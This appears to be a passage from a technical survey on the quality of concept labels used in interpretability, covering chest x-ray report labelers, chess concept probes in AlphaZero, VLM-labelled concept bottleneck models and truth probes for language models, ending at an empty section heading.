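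None of the four fraud papers reports how often each rule was right. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) does so for 42 hand-written business rules, one of which infers a hiring freeze when a company's job postings stop after a period of hiring. A rule may answer a question only if its precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is reliably higher than that of always giving the most common answer. One rule passed, with a precision of 0.74. Three others did better than the base rate of their own answer, so users see their answers as weak guesses, along with the measured precision. The other 38 met neither standard, though they presumably seemed sensible to whoever wrote them. The test used computer-generated firms, so the rules might do better or worse on real ones.

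### Chest x-ray labels taken from reports

Medical researchers have compared rule-made labels with experts' judgements on a larger scale. Hospitals store chest x-rays with the radiologists' written reports, which a program can search for findings. The best-known program comes from *CheXpert* (2019), which also introduced a dataset of 224,316 x-rays from Stanford. The program finds mentions of 14 common observations and classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain.

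The order of the rules matters because one rule treats "exclude" followed by a finding as a denial. If it ran first, "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air around the lung) would count as negative, so an earlier rule marks findings after "cannot exclude" as uncertain. If a report does not mention a finding, the program leaves the label blank, and researchers usually treat a blank as absent.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example of an error that can still occur. A patient with a history of lymphoma came in with a fever. The radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the program labelled the x-ray as showing pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan also had two board-certified radiologists review the labels of some x-rays from CheXpert and from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset labelled by the same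 program, and found substantial disagreement.

This audit does not distinguish errors the program made in reading the report from mismatches between the report and what is visible in the image. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) isolated the mismatches by having radiologists label the reports instead of the program. For 500 x-ray studies, one radiologist labelled the summary section of the report without seeing the image, and five others labelled the image without seeing the report, deciding each label by majority vote.

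Jain and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The lower value for each finding assumes that every "uncertain" label was wrong, and the higher value that every one was right:

| Finding | Images that show it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 261 | 0.74 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 104 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
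| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 151 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 153 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (wide heart and central chest) | 253 | −0.05 to 0.10 |

Across eight findings, the average was between 0.31 and 0.43. Even a program that read every report exactly as the radiologist did would disagree with the image labels this often.

Jain and colleagues asked a radiologist to explain the disagreements, and many were not careless errors. Of the 151 images with an enlarged heart, 101 had a report label of "absent". In intensive care, where patients have repeated x-rays, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. Other mismatches arose because the labelling instructions were to mark only the most specific finding, so a report marked for an enlarged heart got no mark for the broader "enlarged cardiomediastinum".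 For enlarged cardiomediastinum, 223 images were positive when the report label was negative.

In other cases, the report contained more information than the image. Phrases such as "decreased pulmonary edema" show that the report's writer had compared the x-ray with an earlier one. A radiologist who sees only the latest image may find too little fluid to call it edema. The image label is not obviously better here, even though it comes from five experts, because it describes only what is visible, while the report label is closer to the patient's actual condition.

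Many of these errors are systematic, like those of the rule in the 88% example. If radiologists mention an enlarged heart less often in intensive care, a model can learn to assign the label "enlarged heart" less often when the image shows breathing tubes or monitor leads.

Concept researchers already use such labels. Maksudov and colleagues used report labels to make the atelectasis vectors they compared across the NIH and CheXpert collections, and atelectasis is the finding in the table whose agreement depends most on how uncertain wording is treated. CheXpert keeps "uncertain" as a separate label, while the NIH collection often forces such cases into present or absent, according to Rafferty and Rajan. This may be one reason the averaged vectors agreed much less between the two collections than within each.

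Jain and colleagues also trained a model to predict the image labels from the report's text. Its labels matched the image labels better than the labels radiologists assigned from the reports, by an average of 0.12 to 0.21 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. The model's only input is the text, so it has to infer unmentioned findings from the mentioned ones. This makes the labels more accurate on average, but it also links each finding more closely to the findings that usually occur with it. A concept detector trained on these labels could learn to detect those other findings instead.

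Tests against the rules' own output do not reveal these problems. *CheXbert* (2020) reports that a language model trained on the CheXpert program's labels reached an F1 of 0.977 on other reports labelled by the same program. *CheXpert++* (2020) describes another model trained to imitate the program, which gave the same label 99.81% of the time. A clinician reviewed a random sample of the sentences on which the two differed, and preferred the model's label in 59% of cases and the program's in 28%, and rejected both in 13%. The model had probably learned the program's general behaviour without some of its odd exceptions. A test that takes the program's labels as correct would have counted all these differences as the model's mistakes.

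*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) still uses labels that no clinician has checked. They come from two automatic labellers, one of which had instructions to follow the other's conventions. The paper acknowledges that agreement between the labellers does not make the labels a clinical ground truth.

### Chess concepts defined by a program

In chess, a rule can define a concept exactly. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated whether the network of a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game, had developed human concepts. They took labels from functions in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written method for evaluating positions, and added 116 functions of their own. Some functions are simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops,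 while others return a score, such as how mobile White's pieces are compared with Black's.

Such labels contain no errors with respect to their definition, because the function gives the same correct value for a position every time. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 recorded games and fitted a linear probe that predicts each function's value from the activations at one layer of AlphaZero's network. For concepts with a score, they measured success on new positions by

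$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \big(c(x_m) - g(x_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m \big(c(x_m) - \bar{c}\big)^2}$$

where $c(x_m)$ is the function's value for position $x_m$, $g(x_m)$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, $r^2$ rose above 0.75 in the network's middle layers. Many other concepts were also predictable, though McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept.

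McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of the probe's predictions of the overall evaluation. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish's function did, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's function does not need to account for an imminent capture because a separate part of the program searches through the coming moves. A player judging who stands better would consider the hanging queen. In these positions, the label was therefore correct by its own definition but wrong as a description of what people mean by a good position, and AlphaZero's network was closer to the human meaning.

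This problem does not arise for "has both bishops", which every player would define the same way, but it does for "king safety". Stockfish's function combines the number and type of pieces attacking squares near the king, the shelter around it and the number of pawns nearby, with a penalty if the king is on a side of the board without pawns. A programmer chose these factors and their weights. McGrath and colleagues call their choice of Stockfish 8 arbitrary, since another program or another version of Stockfish would give different values, and they note that no grandmaster's judgement is equivalent to Stockfish's evaluation.

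Subjective scores also make it hard to tell why a probe fails. The probes predicted Stockfish's "threats" score relatively poorly. AlphaZero might not represent threats, or it might represent them but weigh them differently from Stockfish. Probes for specific threats, such as whether the opponent can give checkmate, did well, which favours the second explanation. The probes may also have done poorly on the "threats" score because their design let them use only a small share of the activations.

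Some evidence suggests that the computed "king safety" is related to what players mean by the term. McGrath and colleagues showed Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. Before seeing the measurements, he judged that the versions after 32,000 and 64,000 training steps differed mainly in their understanding of king safety. In a separate analysis, Stockfish's king-safety score began to help predict AlphaZero's own evaluations at about 32,000 steps. But several other concepts, including threats and mobility, became useful predictors in the same period, and Kramnik also found the later version somewhat stronger in every respect. A closer test would be to compare Stockfish's scores with strong players' ratings of the king's safety in individual positions, which McGrath and colleagues did not do.

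## Image labels made by other models, checked against people

Unlike a function in a chess program, a VLM has no written definition of "striped" or "pale skin" that anyone can read. It learned how people tend to use such phrases from pictures and their accompanying text, so only a comparison with people's own labels can show whether it uses them the same way.

### Scores, answers and boxes

CLIP supplies labels as scores. The score for an image $I$ and a phrase $T$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

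$$S(I,T) = \langle M_{\mathrm{img}}(I),\, M_{\mathrm{text}}(T) \rangle$$

Here $M_{\mathrm{img}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{text}}$ are the two networks that produce the vectors, with their outputs scaled to length one. A single vector represents the whole image, so the score for "tail" need not depend on the part of the image where a tail would be. The score also has no natural cut-off between present and absent.

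The label-free CBMs of Oikarinen and colleagues learn to reproduce these scores, while another design, LaBo, feeds them straight into the decision layer.

The other way to get labels is to prompt a model with each concept. LLaVA, a VLM that answers questions about images, can give a yes-or-no answer for each one. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts phrases, draws a box around whatever it matches to the phrase and adds a confidence score. VLG-CBM drops the low-confidence boxes and trains its concept layer on the rest. It can also train on image crops from those boxes, which show the concept with little background. Boxes are easier to check than scores because a person can see which part of the image the detector matched to a phrase such as "striped wing".

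Asking LLaVA about each concept takes more computation than labeling with CLIP. To label 25,000 faces for 39 concepts, LLaVA has to answer 975,000 questions, while CLIP processes each face and each concept phrase once, for a total of 25,039 items.

### Three annotators compared with gold labels

Debole and colleagues tested all three annotators on datasets that already had concept labels. Shapes3d contains computer-made pictures of a single object in a room, with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes, and the task is to say whether the object is a red pill. The task for CelebA is to name the celebrity's gender from the other 39 attributes, and for CUB it is to name the bird's species from 112 concepts. A language model would normally write the list of concepts, but here every annotator got the dataset's own list so that each answer could be compared with a gold label.

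The table gives precision, the share of an annotator's marks that are correct, followed by recall, the share of the true cases that it finds:

| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

These are macro averages, which usually means that every possible answer counts equally. Guessing on a yes-or-no concept would then score about 0.5, so CLIP did little better than guessing on CUB, even though Debole and colleagues used some gold labels to find the best cut-off for each concept. On Shapes3d, exactly 5 of the 42 concepts are true of each picture, so random marks would be right about 12% of the time. LLaVA's 13% is hardly better. Debole and colleagues doubt that a VLM has trouble with words like "red" or "cube",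 and suspect that artificial pictures are too unlike its training data.

CelebA's figures are hard to interpret because its human labels are poor for many attributes. If a model's labels for pointy noses differ from CelebA's, they may still be no worse than a second person's.

Grounding DINO's result on CUB is suspiciously good, so it doesn't prove that a model can replace people. About a fifth of CUB's labels are "present", so a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 mean that the detector agreed with roughly 96% of the labels. Crowdworkers' annotations of individual photographs match CUB's usual species-wide labels only about 82% of the time. A detector that judged each photograph by itself should also disagree with the species-wide labels when a wing is hidden or the plumage is unusual.

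One possible explanation is the wording of LLaVA's questions. Debole and colleagues modelled the questions on VLG-CBM's method and report that each began by stating the image's class. An annotator given the species can answer from facts about that species instead of from the image. Grounding DINO's figures would be inflated in a similar way if its queries depended on the species. On CelebA, the class is the person's gender, so a question about lipstick or a moustache first stated whether the face belonged to a man or a woman. LLaVA's labels could therefore encode the gender that the CBM would be trained to predict.

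### Good decisions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on these labels. They say they measured concept accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the same AUC used for the fraud concepts, where guessing scores 0.5. But they report values such as 0.31 and 0.25, which on that scale would mean that the models ranked images largely in reverse.

A later paper shows that this is not what happened. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, tested the same designs on the same datasets and got nearly identical task scores. For LaBo, they give a ROC AUC of 0.72 on Shapes3d, 0.66 on CelebA and 0.66 on CUB, where the earlier paper has 0.31, 0.38 and 0.25. The earlier numbers may be areas under the precision–recall curve, on which guessing scores only as much as the concept's base rate, or about 0.12 to 0.22 on these datasets. The next table uses the later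 AUC values and takes everything else from the earlier paper:

| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | CBM, gold labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | CBM, gold labels | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
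| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | CBM, gold labels | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

On CelebA, all three VLM-based models named the person's gender better than the CBM with gold labels did, although their concepts were much worse. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that each of the 39 concept scores, used alone, would identify the gender of 62% of faces. If the scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, adding all 39 gives

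$$\Phi\big(0.3\sqrt{39}\big) = \Phi(1.87) \approx 0.97$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi(0.3)$ is the original 62%. Nothing in this calculation requires the score for "necktie" to be high when there is a necktie. It needs only to be slightly higher for men.

There is also a more direct route. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that many VLM-based CBMs compute the concepts as a linear function of an image vector and the decision as a linear function of the concepts. The two steps then collapse into one:

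$$W_f\,\big(W_c\, f(x)\big) = W f(x), \qquad W = W_f W_c$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image vector, $W_c$ contains the weights that produce the concept scores, and $W_f$ contains the weights of the decision layer. Together, the two sets of weights form a linear classifier on the image vector. In Tapli and colleagues' experiments, such models still exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

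The concept list still matters if it is short. With 39 phrases, the decision layer can use only 39 directions of the image vector. Telling men from women takes just one direction, which some mixture of "moustache", "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" probably comes close to, but naming 200 bird species takes many more. This may be one reason why LaBo scored only 0.27 on CUB with 112 concepts, whereas its creators had used at least 2,000. Debole and colleagues mainly attribute the low score to LaBo, unlike the other models, having no network trained on birds.

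Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step between the image vector and the concepts. The two layers then no longer collapse into one, so an irrelevant list of concepts lowers the accuracy. They also propose checking the list before training by turning an image's concept scores into shares that add up to one and computing their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. This can expose a list of random strings, but because the scores come from a VLM, low entropy does not show that the concepts that stand out are really in the picture.

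### Leakage, disentanglement and impurity

Debole and colleagues used three measures to find out what else the concept scores contain. For leakage, they sort the concepts by how strongly their gold labels correlate with the final decision, weakest first. They train one linear classifier to make the decision from the first $\ell$ gold labels and another to make it from the model's scores for the same concepts. They repeat this for every $\ell$ from 1 to the number of concepts, $k$. Their formula is equivalent to

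$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\big(F^{\mathrm{pred}}_\ell - F^{\mathrm{gold}}_\ell,\; 0\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \big(1 - F^{\mathrm{gold}}_\ell\big)}$$

where $F^{\mathrm{pred}}_\ell$ and $F^{\mathrm{gold}}_\ell$ are the two classifiers' F1 scores. The numerator is how far the predicted concepts outperform the gold ones, and the denominator is how far anything could. Suppose the gold labels for "blurry" and "pale skin" identify gender with an F1 of 0.5, and the model's scores for the same two concepts reach 0.9. For that pair, the scores have filled 80% of the available gap with information about gender that the gold labels do not contain.

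On artificial data, the measure gave sensible results. It stayed at or below 0.02 for random concepts and for concepts with added noise. When Debole and colleagues wrote the answer into every concept, it rose to between 0.58 and 0.96, depending on how much noise they added to hide the answer.

On CUB, however, the measure fails to detect the clearest case of leakage in the table. The label-free CBM ranked images by concept slightly worse than chance (0.45), yet it classified species with an F1 of 0.68. Its scores must contain plenty of information about the species that the concept names do not express, but its measured leakage is only 0.01. This is probably because the gold labels are species-wide and identify the species almost perfectly, so with enough concepts no model can do much better than they do. Debole and colleagues also warn that a model with poor task accuracy will show little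 leakage whatever its concepts contain.

The measure can also overstate leakage. The CBM trained on LLaVA's answers has a leakage of 0.99 on CelebA, which would be consistent with the questions that mentioned the person's gender. But the formula implies that a classifier using its scores averaged an F1 of at least 0.99 over all the subsets, including the smallest, while the model itself reached only 0.95 with every concept available, so the exact figure is doubtful. Some measured leakage may also be harmless, because the gold labels are only yes or no, while the scores are graded. A score for how grey someone's hair is can legitimately contain more information than the label "grey hair".

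Disentanglement measures whether each score follows one concept or several. Debole and colleagues train a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict every gold concept from all the scores. They record how much the forest relies on score $i$ to predict concept $j$, and divide by the total for score $i$ to get shares $P_{ij}$. The score's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij} \log_k P_{ij}$$

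and the model's is a weighted average over its scores. A score that helps predict only one concept gets 1, and a score that helps equally with all of them gets 0. The scale is forgiving at the top: with 39 concepts, a score that follows two of them equally still gets 0.81. The label-free CBM's 0.29 on CelebA is what a model would get if each score were spread evenly over 13 or 14 concepts. For the CBM with gold labels, 0.74 corresponds to between two and three. On Shapes3d, the label-free model's score for "green object" also followed green and lime floors and walls.

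Some overlap is justified, since bald men more often have beards and a good score for one will carry some information about the other. The third measure, impurity, allows for this by comparing the first forest's table of reliance with that of a second forest, trained to predict the gold concepts from the gold concepts themselves. An impurity of zero means that the scores relate to the concepts just as the concepts relate to each other. On CelebA, the CBM with gold labels had an impurity of 0.13, and the VLM-based ones had 0.16 to 0.20.

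Across 75 trained models, those with more accurate concepts also had higher disentanglement (a rank correlation of 0.86) and lower impurity (−0.76). Leakage was not correlated with either. A developer can therefore roughly estimate disentanglement and impurity from concept accuracy, but has to test for leakage separately.

### Whether CLIP detects the concept or the class

Low agreement with gold labels does not show what CLIP's scores respond to instead. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the score for a part reflects the kind of thing that usually has it. They chose a concept, such as a tail, one class that normally has it and one that never does. They compared CLIP's average score for the concept on three sets of images: the first class with the concept present, the first class with it absent,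 and the second class.

| Dataset | Usual class, concept present | Usual class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On ImageNet, changing the class lowered the score by 4.36, while removing the concept from images of the usual class lowered it by 0.17. On CUB, removing the concept raised the score slightly.

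The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept got the higher average. Random guessing would fail 50% of the time, so CLIP's result on CUB is no better than chance and the other two are only a little better. Comparing averages should be easier than judging single pictures, because averaging partly cancels out the random variation between them. Mistakes in the crowdworkers' annotations could reduce the measured difference on CUB, but the failure rate on ImageNet was still 40% with a separate set of detailed part annotations.

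This is the 88% example from the theory of label errors, with the class as the trigger. A concept layer trained on such scores learns to predict a tail for foxes, so its explanation will include a tail even when the fox's tail is out of the picture. This scores well on ordinary accuracy tests because the tail is visible in most fox pictures.

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a repair that works on the score itself. CLIP's image network divides the picture into patches, and most of the score can be written as a sum of contributions, one for each patch in each part of the network:

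$$S(I,T) = \sum_{l,h,i} A_{i,l,h}(T) + \epsilon$$

$A_{i,l,h}(T)$ is the contribution of patch $i$ through attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\epsilon$ collects the rest. Their method, CHILI, splits these contributions into object and surroundings parts and keeps only the object part. They report that CBMs built this way lose only a little accuracy.

### The case for labels made by models

The main argument for VLM labels is still their wide coverage, but models trained on them also have good task accuracy. With the same list of concepts, the label-free CBM came within 0.03 of the CBM with gold labels on Shapes3d and within 0.01 on CUB, and beat it on CelebA. Its creators reported higher accuracy on CUB with a list of 370 concepts. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list put the VLM-based models at a disadvantage.

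Tapli and colleagues' results with random strings weaken the argument from accuracy, because a longer list can raise accuracy whatever its phrases mean. The published lists for CUB contain some strange phrases. The label-free list included "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond, and all three VLM-based designs listed bird calls, which can't be seen in a photograph.

Human labels do not prevent leakage either. The CBM with gold labels had a leakage of 0.41 on CelebA, about the same as LaBo's, and the highest leakage of the four models on CUB. Debole and colleagues add that leakage may not always be bad, since in some settings it makes a model respond better to interventions.

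Defenders can also point out that the annotators in these tests are old. CLIP dates from 2021, and Debole and colleagues chose LLaVA-Phi3 to balance performance and efficiency, leaving out larger models, such as the vision version of Llama 3.2, because they needed too much computing power. None of the audits covers the leading multimodal models of 2026, which might be far better at telling whether a fox's tail is in the picture. The failure rates therefore describe the labels researchers have mostly used, not the best labels a model could now produce. But researchers still use the old annotators. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, takes its concept labels for two of its four datasets from CLIP.

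Even a better annotator would have to be checked against gold labels to find out how well it works on a given task. Grounding DINO was the best of the three annotators on CUB but nearly useless on Shapes3d, and a user could not have told this from its output alone.

### Adding a few hundred images labelled by experts

If some gold labels are necessary anyway, they can also help to train the model. The hybrid design in *Concepts Worth Having*, called VH-CBM, ignores what the VLM says about each concept and uses only its image vectors. Experts label a small number of images, and a *Gaussian process* spreads their labels to the others. This is a statistical method that predicts a value for a new point from the known values of nearby points and also says how uncertain the prediction is. The similarity of two images with vectors $z$ and $z'$ is

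$$K(z,z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where training sets the scale $\alpha$ and the distance $\rho$. At distance $\rho$, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at three times that distance it is about 1%. An image surrounded by labelled birds with striped wings gets a confident "striped wing", and one far from every labelled image gets an uncertain answer. If only one value can be true, as with the colour of a wall, the method predicts all the values together, so evidence for red counts against blue. A linear decision layer then learns from the predicted concepts on the whole training set, which needs no further concept labels.

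Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds. In each round, they drew 95 images and requested labels only for the concepts where the model's predictions were most uncertain. For CelebA, they requested 2,340 of the 3,705 possible labels per round. The final total, equivalent to 340 fully labelled images, is 0.71% of the training data for Shapes3d, 1.4% for CelebA, 4.8% for a set of skin lesions and 7% for CUB. Even the 1.4% for CelebA requires 13,260 judgements, because each face has 39 attributes.

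The table compares concept AUC. DINO (version 3) is a network trained on images alone, without any text:

| Dataset | Best model with VLM labels only | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINO | Ordinary CBM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
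| CUB | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On three of the four datasets, an ordinary CBM trained only on the 340 labelled images had better concepts than any model with VLM labels for the whole training set. Most of VH-CBM's advantage on those datasets therefore comes from having human labels at all. The method itself adds more when the concepts are measured by F1, which depends on choosing a good cut-off. VH-CBM with CLIP had an F1 of 0.91 on Shapes3d and 0.82 on CUB, compared with 0.77 and 0.70 for the ordinary CBM with the same number of labelled images.

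The DINO column suggests that language contributes little, since DINO's image vectors worked as well as CLIP's or better even though DINO has never learned any phrases. CLIP's vectors seem to place similar images close together even where its scores for phrases are unreliable. With DINO's vectors, a simple linear classifier trained on the same number of labelled images did about as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and on the skin lesions.

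The skin lesion dataset is the closest one here to a medical test. Experts sorted its roughly 10,000 images into seven types of lesion, which serve as the concepts. The task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. All three designs that relied on VLM labels predicted the concepts at close to chance, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57. They also did poorly on the task, with F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.57, compared with 0.67 to 0.69 for VH-CBM.

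That differs from CelebA, where decisions were excellent despite poor concepts. General-purpose image networks encode a lot of information about men's and women's faces, and concept scores can carry it whatever the concepts are called, but these networks encode little about lesions. A VLM trained on medical images might label lesions better. The seven types are also diagnoses rather than visible properties such as an irregular border, so the experiment doesn't show how well a VLM recognises the signs a dermatologist would mention in an explanation.

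VH-CBM's predictions are also well calibrated, so about 80% of the concepts to which it gives a probability of 80% are present. Its average calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04. LaBo's was between 0.77 and 0.89 because its similarity scores are not probabilities. Even the CBM with all the gold labels had errors of 0.32 to 0.41, perhaps because its training gave extra weight to rare concepts. Good calibration helps readers of an explanation see which concepts to check by eye.

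### Letting one correction change the others

Checking concepts by eye takes time, so a CBM should learn as much as possible from each correction. In an ordinary CBM, a correction changes only the concept that the user corrected. Latent class CBMs also update the rest. They assume that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, which the model finds for itself, and that the concepts are independent of each other within a type. When the user reveals the values of some concepts, the model reweights the types:

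$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_m \pi_m L_m}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of type $k$ before the correction, $\pi_k'$ its probability afterwards, and $L_k$ the probability of the revealed values within that type. Suppose a face is equally likely to be of a dressed-up or a casual type, that earrings occur in 80% of the first and 20% of the second, and a necklace in 75% and 25%. The model starts with a 50% probability for the necklace. If the user confirms the earrings, the dressed-up type rises to 80% and the necklace to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%.

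On CUB, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised species accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a standard CBM with yes-or-no concepts. CUB suits the method well because its species-wide labels make the concepts depend very strongly on each other.

The same structure makes it easy to train with missing labels. The model multiplies the probabilities of the labels that exist and leaves out the others, so nobody has to enter "absent" for a concept that no one checked. A developer could therefore drop a VLM's labels for the concepts it handles badly and keep the rest.

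Wrong labels have a different effect if they follow a pattern. If CLIP marks a tail on every fox, the model will learn a hidden type in which tails are nearly certain. A user who confirms the pointed ears will then raise the model's predicted probability of a tail that may not be in the picture.

The paper's results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small pictures of objects and animals, do not test for this, because CLIP supplied all the concept labels, 143 per picture in CIFAR-10 and 892 in CIFAR-100. The model's concept accuracy of 86.5% on CIFAR-10 therefore measures its agreement with CLIP. The simulated interventions also use CLIP's labels as the "true" values that the user enters. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy over the course of the corrections was 51.0%, compared with 45.2% for the standard CBM, but that gain assumes a user who agrees with CLIP about every concept.

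## Concept labels for language models taken from generated text

For language models, researchers often choose a concept label first and then generate text to fit it, whereas a VLM labels existing pictures. They do this because few collections of real text are labeled for concepts such as "dishonest" or "envious".

The simplest way to generate labeled text is to fill in a template. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled in "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries, and each statement's label depends only on whether the city is in that country. Instructing a language model to write the text covers more concepts. A researcher asks for a dishonest answer or a polite email, then labels the result "dishonest" or "polite" to match the request. She can also have another model classify a finished passage and use its answer as the label.

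These methods fail in different ways. A template sentence about a small town is either true or false, but the model under study may not have learned which. A model prompted to be dishonest may produce a true statement, which will still be labeled "dishonest". A model used as a judge may label a passage incorrectly.

### What else separates the two sets

A probe trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong feature. Suppose a researcher asks a language model for a polite request and a blunt one, and gets "Could you please send me the report when you have a moment? Thank you!" and "Send me the report." The polite request is also longer (14 words against 4), ends with an exclamation mark and contains "please" and "thank you". If the other pairs look like this one, a CAV can separate the two sets perfectly by length, and its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same generator will make it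 seem to represent politeness.

Two more sentences would expose the mistake. "After you" is polite but short, and "Please stop wasting my time with your endless questions, thank you very much" is rude but long. A detector of either length or the words "please" and "thank you" gets both wrong.

### Why "not" can reverse a truth probe

Researchers have tested truth more thoroughly in this way than any other concept. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30b, using true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. A probe on the last layer was right 82.6% of the time on scientific facts, which they had left out of training. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8%, and probes on two other layers reached only 37.3%. Guessing would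 give about 50%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised these figures only to between 52.6% and 60.1%.

Marks and Tegmark measured a feature that could cause such a reversal, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text. Its correlation with truth was 0.85 for their plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. The second correlation was negative because, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

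A small calculation shows what follows. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The product $a = tp$ is then +1 whenever the city and the country belong together. A probe that gives weight $w_t$ to truth and $w_a$ to this association has the score

$$s = w_t\,t + w_a\,a = (w_t + w_a\,p)\,t$$

On plain statements, the score is $(w_t+w_a)\,t$, so training on them alone does not determine how the weight is split between truth and association. On negated statements, the score is $(w_t-w_a)\,t$, so if association has the larger weight, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. If the training set has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, $a$ no longer correlates with $t$, and a least-squares probe gives $a$ no weight.

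Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements and their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. In their two larger models, probes trained on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" classified unrelated statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy.

They also tested whether their directions influence LLaMA-2-13B's answers. They showed the model a false translation, added a direction to its activations and measured how far its verdict moved towards "true". A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true translations. The direction given by the difference between the mean activations for true and false city statements scored 0.77, or 0.85 with negated statements included. But a direction from nonfactual text, labelled only by whether it ended in a likely or an unlikely word, scored 0.70. Truth and likelihood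 have a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, so moving the verdict does not show which of them a direction represents.

The result also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on plain city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, the probes separated new plain statements almost perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, which is the reversal in the formula. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well. Using later layers is not enough, however, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes used some of the last layers of their model and failed.

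Truth probes trained on simpler statements also fail on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these sentences had an AUC of 0.82, so the activations contain information about whether they are true. A probe trained on sentences listing only two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on the five-city sentences. A researcher who had trained only on the shorter lists might have concluded that the activations lack this information.

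### Lies written to order

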